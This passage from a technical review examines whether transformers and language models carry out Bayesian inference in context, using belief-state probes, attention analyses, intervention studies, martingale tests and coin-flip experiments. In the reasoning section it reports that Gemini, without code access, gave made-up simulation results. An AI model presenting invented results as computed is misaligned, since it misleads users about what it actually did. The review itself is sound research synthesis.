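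For this process, no single layer gave a good linear reading of the beliefs, but the activations of all layers joined together did. Shai and colleagues then compared the distances between pairs of belief states read from the network with the distances between the exact beliefs, which gave an $R^2$ of 0.95, and with the distances between next-token forecasts, which gave only 0.31. The activations therefore seem to hold more than the forecast. However, joining four layers gives the probe at least 256 inputs, and there are at most 2,046 binary sequences of up to ten tokens, so a good fit is easier to get. The shuffled and held-out fits were for Mess3, not this process.

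A network has a reason to keep such distinctions, because two contexts with the same forecast now may need different forecasts later. A recurrent network has to carry the difference in its state, since it cannot look back at earlier tokens. A transformer can look back, and Shai and colleagues concede that the argument is much less clear for it. They also mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not strictly require a linear encoding, even though training happened to produce one.

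Researchers must also choose which beliefs to probe for, because infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues use beliefs over the states of a minimal model, arguing that it corresponds to a canonical description of the possible futures.

### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention works differently. In one parallel step, it adds up vectors from the earlier positions, with weights that are never negative. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a network can calculate under this restriction. Their answer for position $d$ is

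$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\,p(S_d \mid x_s) - \pi\,\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $\pi$ is its distribution before any evidence. Each token contributes a correction as if it were the only token seen. In Mess3, if $m$ is the chance of moving to each of the other states, a correction shrinks by a factor of $1-3m$ for every step back in the sequence.

In a noisier version of the process, with $m = 0.15$ and a probability of 0.6 for a state's own letter, the exact belief after A and then B is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), and the sum gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127). The two can differ more when the evidence is repetitive. During a long run of As, the exact belief in state 1 levels off at 0.82, but the sum climbs to 0.93 because it counts each A in full, even when earlier As made it expected. With the 2024 parameters, the sum reaches 1.29 after two As, which is too large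 to be a probability.

Piotrowski and colleagues compared this formula with one-layer transformers trained on a range of Mess3 processes. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained sum and differed visibly from the exact beliefs. The layer's MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each position separately, then warped this fractal into the pattern of the exact beliefs. In the network for $m = 0.15$, attention weights shrank to about 0.55 of their value with each step back, as predicted, and hardly depended on which letters had appeared. The match was closest when a state's own letter had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

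The formula also implies that one attention head is not enough when $m$ is above 1/3. The state then changes so readily that an A one step ago is evidence *against* state 1 now, and the corrections alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce this pattern because its weights are never negative. As expected, networks with one head learned a distorted set of beliefs and predicted worse, while networks with two heads, one for each sign, recovered the correct pattern.

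This is stronger evidence than the original probe gave, because the theory predicted attention weights and the number of heads as well as a quantity that can be read from the activations. But the predicted token embeddings had the wrong sign at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the MLP's warping. The networks also had only one layer, and their data came from the Mess3 family, where beliefs and forecasts are interchangeable.

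### Several latents at once

A text has a topic, an author and many other latent properties, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how a network handles this. They ran five independent processes in parallel. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were of a more general type, whose state is also a vector of three numbers but not a set of probabilities. Each of the 432 possible combinations of the five outputs became a single token, so a token's label didn't show that it had parts.

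A joint belief over five three-state processes consists of $3^5 = 243$ probabilities, which must sum to one, so it can vary in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs can vary in two dimensions each, or ten in total. If the processes are independent, the joint posterior is the product of the five separate ones, so the smaller representation loses no information.

The trained network used the smaller representation. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The result was similar in a network whose residual stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint state. Linear regression recovered the pattern of each process. To find where each pattern was stored, the researchers varied one process at a time and measured the subspace in which the activations moved. The dimensions of the five subspaces added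 up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they were nearly orthogonal.

The output format may explain part of this factored structure. A token's probability is the product of five probabilities, one for each process, so its log-probability is a sum of five terms. The last layer would therefore have a factored form even if it encoded only the next-token forecast. The paper acknowledges that each process's state corresponds one-to-one with its next-output forecast, so the experiment can test the shape of the representation but not whether it holds more than the forecast. But the factored structure was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer, which the output format doesn't directly explain.

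The researchers then made the processes depend on one another. In one experiment, they arranged the processes in a chain, with each responding to the outputs of those before it. Separate beliefs about each process are still a complete summary, because the tokens reveal those outputs, and the network again stored these beliefs separately.

In another experiment, noise replaced some tokens at random. If a token is very unlikely given the belief about one process, it is probably noise, and an observer should also discount it as evidence about the other four. The beliefs therefore depend on each other, and storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks' activations nonetheless shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With 20% noise, the number of dimensions stayed close to ten, and with more noise it slowly grew.

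The paper interprets this as a built-in preference for factored representations. Recurrent networks partly shared this preference. Counting only the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance could miss links between beliefs if the network stores those links in the remaining 5%, so the networks may have lost less information than the count suggests. Still, the early collapse is hard to explain if a network simply moves towards the exact joint posterior. A language model with the same preference might track topic and author separately and neglect evidence that links them.

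### A posterior or a summary of the data?

A network can also predict perfectly from something simpler than a posterior. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from the idea of a *predictive sufficient statistic*. This is any summary $s$ of the tokens so far that is as good for forecasting as the tokens themselves:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p\big(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})\big)$$

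The embedding of a perfect predictor must contain a statistic of the past that is enough to predict the next observation, such as the numbers of heads and tails for coin tosses, or the posterior over the next hidden state for a hidden Markov model. Zhang, Li and Griffiths trained three-layer transformers on three kinds of data to see whether probes could find such a statistic.

The first kind included numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. A linear probe recovered both the average and the spread of the numbers so far, even though the network's loss rewarded only predicting the average. The probe also worked on sequences from a different prior. After ten numbers, a probe could recover the tenth almost exactly but the other nine only roughly, so the network had not just memorised its input.

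For a hidden Markov model with four states, the probe recovered the posterior with 91% accuracy. From the same embedding, it reached only 60% for the output of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely path of states. That gap overstates how much better the embedding encodes the posterior, because Viterbi uses the whole sequence, including tokens the network had not yet seen. With one more token in the embedding, the accuracy for Viterbi rose to 81%.

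The third task had 784 hypotheses, each a rectangle on a grid, and the network received random points from inside one of them. When the grid was evenly spaced, a linear probe with a softmax output identified the rectangle with 87% accuracy after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. A linear classifier can find the nearest rectangle from only four numbers, the highest and lowest coordinates of the points, so this accuracy doesn't show that the 128-number embedding encodes a posterior over all 784 rectangles. After 50 points, the posterior is also concentrated almost entirely on one rectangle, so a correct answer is little evidence of whether the network represents degrees of belief. The squared error for the full posterior was much larger after 20 points (0.173) than after 50 (0.008).

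Being able to read a sufficient statistic from the activations is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, since the table of head counts from the coin example also contains one. To support the claim that the network encodes beliefs about the latents, a probe must recover the posterior when the prior matters and the evidence is still ambiguous, and it must do so better than it could from a plain summary of the tokens.

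### Changing what the probe reads

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes stricter requirements than successful probing alone. The states read from a network should also follow the right transitions on new sequences, and changing those states should change the output in the expected way. The paper also compares each trained network with an untrained one, which is a useful baseline because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input.

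In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran the missing intervention on the Mess3 network from 2024. They made the smallest change to the activations that would make a probe output a chosen belief, then compared the network's new forecast with the one implied by that belief. They tested probes fitted with ordinary least squares, as in the original study, and with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. For comparison, they also trained a pair of directions directly on the results of interventions.

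| Method | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error of the forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read the beliefs best had almost no effect on the forecast. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

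$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance of the activations} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ received 91.5% of the squared weight. Variation that small is below the usual rounding error for numbers near one, so this particular direction may be a numerical artefact. Pushing the activations along it has no effect on the forecast, but this doesn't mean that the network ignores the belief.

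The problem also occurs outside toy networks. Emneby and colleagues found the same contrast for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model. Changing the year along the least-squares direction was no better than leaving it unchanged, whereas the best ridge direction roughly halved the error. In this model, the useless weight was spread over many directions.

The ridge result shows that the Mess3 network's output depends on something close to the belief. But reading the belief along the directions the output depends on is about 40 times less accurate, and the triangle is visibly distorted. This is probably because the last step turns activations into log-probabilities, while the belief is linear in the probabilities. Some of the detail in the near-perfect fractal from 2024 thus seems to come from directions that hardly affect the output.

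More importantly, the intervention was at the end of the network, on a process where the belief and the next-token forecast determine each other, so it could not change one without changing the other. A decisive experiment would alter an earlier layer of the RRXOR network so that the belief changes but the next-token forecast does not, and then check the forecasts for later tokens.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested a small open pretrained language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave it long sequences from hidden Markov models without any fine-tuning, so it had to learn each process from the prompt. They probed only the leading principal components of its activations, to avoid directions with little variance. With 243 components, the probe recovered the exact belief over three hidden states almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

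The interventions used pairs of sequences that favoured different hidden states, and copied activations at one position from one run into the other. They copied the whole vector, only its leading components, or only the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading. All three could move the forecast towards the one implied by the belief for the other sequence. However, when the hidden states were persistent and the tokens noisy, even copying the whole vector had no such effect in the first three layers, although the belief was already easy to read there. Later layers can probably rebuild the original belief from the other positions, which the copy leaves unchanged.

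OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, failed more clearly. A probe could read the exact belief well, but none of the interventions worked. Copying the whole vector at the last layer gives the model's own output for the other sequence, so a failure there means that the model's forecasts did not follow the belief even without an intervention.

Dai and colleagues also tried other quantities as targets. Forecasts from a simple table of which token follows which were easy to read from the activations in every setting, but changing them had almost no effect when good prediction required a longer memory. Of these alternatives, changing forecasts from a weighted sum over the last few tokens had the strongest effect. They conclude that language models seem to learn approximations that resemble gradient descent and use only a finite window of recent tokens, and that the models do not carry out optimal,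 iterative inference. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because the weighted-sum target is itself a next-token forecast and so already close to the output. But the constrained updates in Piotrowski's networks are also sums of separate contributions from recent tokens, so the two findings broadly agree.

For ordinary in-context learning, nobody has an exact posterior to use as a target. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small subspace that encodes the task. They gave Llama-3-8B (2024) prompts with 12 examples of a factual relation, such as countries and their capitals. Its accuracy was 66% with correct examples and 40% with corrupted ones. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 from the correct run into the corrupted one raised accuracy to 60.5%, while copying the other 4,023 left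 it at 40%.

They also copied activations from prompts about a different relation. Copying them within the learned subspace switched the answer to the new relation in 59% of cases, compared with about 2% for a random subspace of the same size and 3% for one learned from unrelated tasks. The subspace clearly matters for the answer, but the copied activations may contain the answer itself rather than a belief about the task, because layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model and the activations came from runs that had already processed the same query.

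Different prompts about the same relation also moved closer together within the subspace as the number of examples increased, with most of the change between one and four examples. A posterior would narrow in this way, but so would any estimate that averages over the examples.

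## Do large language models update their predictions as Bayes' rule requires?

Large language models learn from natural text, which has no exact posterior predictive to compare their predictions with. Researchers can still check conditions that a Bayesian forecaster must meet whatever its prior. They can also put a problem with a known Bayesian answer in the prompt, such as estimating a coin's bias.

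### Forecasts that should not drift

The martingale property, which researchers also tested on TabPFN and the bandit networks, requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probability. To test it on a language model, they let the model generate the next coin toss, add it to the list of tosses and forecast again. The generated toss contains no new information about the coin, so the forecast should not change on average.

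For exchangeable data, the property follows in two steps. Order doesn't affect the probabilities, so given the first $n$ items, the next item and the one after it have the same distribution:

$$p(x_{n+2} = a \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} = a \mid x_{1:n})$$

We can also expand the left-hand side over the possible values $b$ of the item in between:

$$p(x_{n+2} = a \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_b p(x_{n+1} = b \mid x_{1:n})\; p(x_{n+2} = a \mid x_{1:n},\, x_{n+1} = b)$$

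The right-hand sides of the two equations are therefore equal, which is the martingale property.

The two-coin forecaster passes this test, as shown earlier. Suppose instead that a model gives heads a probability of 2/3, and its forecast would move to 0.8 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 0.733, so the model's probability of heads would rise without any new toss.

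Passing proves little, since a forecaster that answers 0.5 forever also passes.

### Tests on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They use a drug trial to illustrate why a model's forecasts should not drift as it generates data. A company with results for half of its patients might have a language model generate the other half, then decide whether to stop the trial early. If the forecasts drift, the decision depends on how many patients the model generates.

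The experiments used three kinds of data: coin tosses with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7; draws from a Gaussian with unknown mean and a variance of 1; and patient records written in words. In the records, 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of patients with a fever had a disease. The prompt stated that the data were independent and identically distributed. For each setting, the experiments compared the drift within 80 or 200 language model continuations to the drift within continuations from a Bayesian reference model.

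Given 50 coin tosses, the models' continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of the reference model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Continuations of 100 tosses fell outside this range more often. When the continuation was ten times as long as the data, the open models drifted steadily towards one side of the coin.

The models did worse on Gaussian data. With a true mean of −1 and 100 draws in the prompt, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on continuations of 50 draws. GPT-3.5 departed from Bayes' rule in another way, as its draws had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 must generate draws with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

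Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks. They estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and used the spread of the estimates to measure the model's uncertainty. This spread should roughly halve for a Bayesian when the number of tosses quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian reference.

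### How much does a violation prove?

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their own paper contains the materials for several objections.

Small errors accumulate over a long continuation. If a model had a 1% chance of departing from the Bayesian forecast at each step, it would do so at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and in 63% of 100-step ones. For this reason they gave more weight to short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on long runs of coin tosses are thus compatible with a good approximation at each step. This is a less convincing excuse for the Gaussian and clinical failures, which appeared in short continuations. (A Gaussian draw takes several tokens, though, so each one offers more chances for error.)

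Instruction tuning may also interfere. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models, generally did worst, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-3, which is otherwise similar. But Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B also failed on the Gaussian data without instruction tuning, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

The third objection is that the model may not treat the data as exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if its predictions are exchangeable in context. A list of "random" digits on a web page may well contain patterns, and a forecaster that gives this possibility some weight need not have the martingale property. According to the prompt, the tosses were independent, but a model may give such statements little weight, as the coin experiments below suggest.

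The tests rule out Bayesian accounts in which the latent is a fixed bias or mean and the data are independent given that latent. Changing the prior doesn't seem to make such accounts fit. GPT-3.5's overconfidence with few tosses would require a strong prior near the true bias, but its wide spread with many tosses is incompatible with such a prior.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row and recorded the exact probability of each option at every step. For Llama on a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn independently from the model removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions.

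Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief but reaches it only after a few steps. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Llama answered 78% of one set of commonsense questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its answer from a long list of answers, excluding the independent ones at the start. The forecasts had stabilized around something less accurate than the model's first answer. A model that copies its earlier answers would also produce stable averages, and Kim and colleagues note that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a Bayesian interpretation.

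### Coin flips and the weight of old evidence

With coin flips, researchers can study a model's prior and its updates separately. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) first examined the prior in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave several small open models, including Gemma-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 50 variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads.

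They then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands heads. This had little effect on the models without instruction tuning, which gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%. Larger models in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones.

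Gupta and colleagues call these priors miscalibrated, and they are as predictions of actual coin flips. But a language model predicts text about coins, and people may write "heads" more often than "tails" after such a phrase. If so, the bias could be an accurate prior for the training data.

Actual flips in the prompt had more influence than the description. Three examples already brought the forecasts much closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 did not close the gap completely. To study the update itself, they used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the models with a Bayesian forecaster that keeps running counts $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, but shrinks both before adding each new flip:

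$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad p(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the standard update for a fixed coin. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total count levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which we can call the effective memory. The best-fitting values varied widely:

| Model | Discount $\gamma$ | Effective memory (flips) |
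|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues report that the discounted forecaster fits some models almost perfectly. They add that instruction tuning generally shortens the memory, but this holds for only two of the three pairs in the table.

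Discounting old flips might be an error, or it might reflect a prior under which the coin can change. In this experiment the coin did change, so discounting improves the forecast. After all 100 flips, about half are heads, so a forecaster who assumes the coin never changes would predict heads with probability 0.5, when the true chance is 0.25. Natural text also changes topic and speaker, so giving recent evidence more weight should help a model predict it.

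A prior of this kind can't plausibly explain the shortest memories. With $\gamma = 0.31$, the latest flip accounts for 69% of the forecast, which makes sense only if the coin changes every flip or two.

The martingale test can't settle whether a language model updates by Bayes' rule, because the discounted forecaster passes it. If the total count is $S$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected new count of heads is $\gamma p S + p$ and the new total is $\gamma S + 1$, so the expected new forecast is again $p$. But a forecaster that expects the coin to be replaced occasionally would fail. Its predictions for distant flips return towards what it would predict for an average coin, so its forecasts drift in that direction as it generates flips.

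Both studies tested Mistral-7B. In the 2024 tests, where the coin stayed the same, the model's uncertainty shrank almost as fast as that of a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin. Its uncertainty could not have shrunk like that with a constant memory of three flips, because earlier flips would have had almost no effect. How much the model discounts older flips therefore seems to depend on the data, as it would under a prior that allows the coin to change. But the two studies also worded their prompts differently, and nobody seems to have fitted both kinds of forecaster to the same model.

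### What averaging over orders hides

If order carries no information, a Bayesian gives the same forecast for every order of the examples. Language models don't. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much the error costs in log loss. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average over orders. Then

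$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

where $J$ is the cost of relying on one order instead of the average. Suppose the right forecast is 0.7, and half of the orders give 0.6 while the other half give 0.8. The average cost is then 0.036 bits, all of it due to order, and averaging removes it. If the orders give 0.8 and 0.9, the average cost is 0.131 bits and averaging still leaves 0.104. Order effects cancel only to the extent that the errors lie on both sides of the right answer.

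For Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 256 coin flips in the prompt, using a single order of the flips instead of averaging forecasts over different orders added 0.020 bits of log loss per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The averaged forecasts were within about 0.002 bits of the Bayesian ones. A forecaster that discounts older flips by a factor of about 0.95 per flip, and so has an effective memory of only some 18 flips, would also lose roughly 0.020 bits, which makes log loss a lenient measure of how far a model departs from Bayes' rule on coins.

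Averaging over all orders of the flips also hides discounting, which means giving less weight to earlier flips. Each flip is the most recent one equally often, so the average prediction of a forecaster with a short memory is almost exactly the overall proportion of heads. A model that forgets nearly everything could therefore still be Bayesian in expectation.

After 256 flips, the proportion of heads is almost the same as the Bayesian forecast, so small samples are more informative. With four observations of a four-valued symbol, the order-averaged forecast of the smaller Qwen model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. But raw frequencies are a weak comparison because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Adding one to every count removes most of the difference, and this correction is itself Bayesian updating from a uniform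 prior. The result shows that the model smooths its frequencies sensibly, but not much about how it does so.

Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. When they restarted the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, forecasts varied 21 times less with the order of the examples, though the log loss rose slightly. Small transformers they trained without positional encodings showed no order effects.

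In practice, the order of the examples may matter less than these tests suggest. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaging the model's forecasts over 16 orders improved accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. When a Bayesian analysis requires exchangeable forecasts, researchers can impose exchangeability at inference time, as *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) does.

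### Inferring the latent and using it

A coin has a single unknown number, and the forecast for the next flip is that number's posterior mean. In most tasks the latent $z$ differs from the target $y$, and the forecast depends on both the posterior over $z$ and the mapping from $z$ to $y$. A model could therefore infer $z$ well but predict $y$ badly, because it has the wrong mapping or doesn't combine the mapping with its posterior. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They supplied the evidence one turn at a time and asked about $z$ and $y$ separately.

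In their coin task, forecasts for different coins differed more clearly in larger models. The smaller models' forecasts were often too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts were often too close to 0 or 1.

The film task has a genuine latent variable, the user's type. The prompt describes four types of user by their average rating for each film, with titles and genres removed. The model then receives 50 ratings from a new user and answers two multiple-choice questions, one about the user's type and one about the user's rating of another film. The table gives the distance between each model's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

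| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The four models closest to the Bayesian reference on the user's type were the furthest from it on the new rating. This is partly an artefact of the task, because the reference used each type's full distribution of ratings, but the prompt gave only averages. A model that has identified the type and puts nearly all its probability on four stars may have the right average and still be far from a reference that spreads its probability over three, four and five. Errors in the average rating generally fell or levelled off as evidence accumulated.

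To test the mapping from type to rating more directly, Samanta and colleagues asked a further question that named the type the model itself considered most likely. The rating forecasts of some models improved, so those models had identified useful information about the user but had not fully used it in their original forecast. The gains were modest and uneven, so for many models the mapping probably contributed to the error too.

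Results were similar in medical triage. A simulated patient either described symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a self-diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models assigned a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's true style, but errors in judging urgency stayed roughly flat. Naming the style helped several of the mid-sized and large models. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models pushed intermediate cases towards the extremes and labelled 54 to 95% of the urgent ones as emergencies.

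In the social-judgment task, the models judged from Reddit posts whether the poster was at fault in a conflict. They were more lenient towards the poster when they took part in a conversation than when they only read the same facts. The poster's style had no clear effect on the final verdict. Neither of these tasks has an exact posterior, so they can show that a forecast changes when it shouldn't, or fails to improve, but they can't measure how far it is from Bayes' rule.

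These results concern models' answers to questions, which may not match whatever posterior the network uses internally. Answering "Which type of user is this?" is a separate prediction task from predicting ratings. A model might use information about the user to predict ratings without being able to state it. It might also identify the type by comparing averages in the prompt, a calculation it does not use to predict ratings. Instruction tuning can also make the probabilities of answer letters overconfident. In the coin task, the answer is a single probability, which many different posteriors over the bias could imply.

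*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured language models' internal and verbal beliefs in games with hidden information. Both kinds of belief were updated approximately as Bayes' rule requires at first, but followed it less closely over long interactions. The decline therefore isn't just due to errors in how the models state their beliefs.

### Stated priors and implicit priors

If a model's answers reflect the latent variable model behind its predictions, its stated prior should match the implicit prior in those predictions. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, compared the two for GPT-3.5-turbo on medical prediction tasks. They got the stated prior by asking, in 100 different phrasings, for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear model, such as the effect of a patient's blood pressure on the risk of heart disease. They got the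 implicit prior by giving GPT-3.5-turbo random inputs and no training data, asking it to predict as a linear model would, and fitting coefficients to its predictions.

The priors differed on all five medical datasets. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum), the distance between them ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The implicit priors often centred close to zero and contained less information. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has relevant medical knowledge but fails to use it when predicting.

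They then tested the update by adding 25 labelled patients to the prompt. Only two datasets allowed a fair test, because on the others either the model's predictions stopped being roughly linear or the data were private. The new implicit coefficients agreed with a Bayesian update of the implicit prior on the diabetes data but not on the heart disease data. This 2023 model's stated prior was also a poor guide to its implicit one.

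A third way to estimate a prior is to fit it to the learning curve, which shows how predictions improve as the prompt gains examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a curve from Bayes' rule, with terms for the prior probability of each task, the probability of an example under each task, and the efficiency of learning. For example, suppose a behaviour has a prior probability of one in a million, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under that behaviour as under the alternative. Ten examples bring the behaviour to about even odds, since $4^{10}$ is about a million.

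On GPT-2 models, the law fitted about as accurately as existing scaling laws. On larger instruction-tuned models, it predicted when additional examples would bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed. The fit alone doesn't favour a Bayesian mechanism, because other curves fit equally well. The law's efficiency term also makes it somewhat easier to fit, because the term adjusts how much each example counts, which exact Bayesian updating would not allow.

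### Bayes' rule worked out in text

The newest models can reason at length before answering, which most of these tests excluded. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 (both 2026) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

The first test checked whether the models' stated probabilities obey basic rules, such as that a more specific event cannot be more likely than a general one. When the models were asked about related events in separate conversations, their answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in only 1 of 30. The models can thus keep their answers consistent with text they can see, but their answers in separate conversations don't come from one consistent set of probabilities.

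The main test used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt contained the prior, the exact distributions behind each experiment and the results so far, and the model had to give the posterior over the classes. Without reasoning, every model was far from the exact answer. With reasoning, the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models came very close in the simpler worlds, however many results they had to combine. In harder worlds the posterior has no simple formula. Gemini identified the need for a simulation, but without access to code it reported made-up results. With a Python tool it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right posterior.

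Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, with the model's own judgement of how well each answer fits each animal as the conditional mapping. No outside source supplies the right probabilities, so the game tests consistency. Reasoning again helped, and the larger Gemma 4 model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The success with reasoning is evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule step by step. But in the protein worlds, the prompt supplies the prior and the mapping, and the model writes out the calculation, so the result is weak evidence about whether the network performs such inference implicitly when it predicts ordinary text. The failures without reasoning are also weak evidence, because the model had to turn a page of distributions into eight explicit probabilities without writing down any intermediate steps, which ordinary next-token prediction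 rarely requires.

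## What could the latent variables of natural text be?

When data come from coin flips or a hidden Markov model, researchers choose the latent variable themselves. For natural text, they have to propose one and look for signs of it in a trained model. The main proposals are topics, tasks, authors and facts about the world.

### Topics

The most precise proposal comes from topic models. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model, the words of a document are independent given its mixture of $K$ topics, with weights $\theta_k$ and word distributions $\beta_k$:

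$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, \beta_k(w_i)$$

Word order doesn't affect this probability, so the words are exchangeable. Words in real text aren't exchangeable, but *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) argues that a text's topics depend little on word order. A good next-token predictor should therefore still encode something like $\theta$.

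To test this, they fitted LDA to 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 informal online posts, and to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained a linear probe to predict each document's topic mixture from the activations of language models released between 2018 and 2023. The table shows how often the probe's main topic for a document matched LDA's.

| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
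|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 62.4% | 43.1% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT (110M) | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| Untrained GPT-2 (124M) | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

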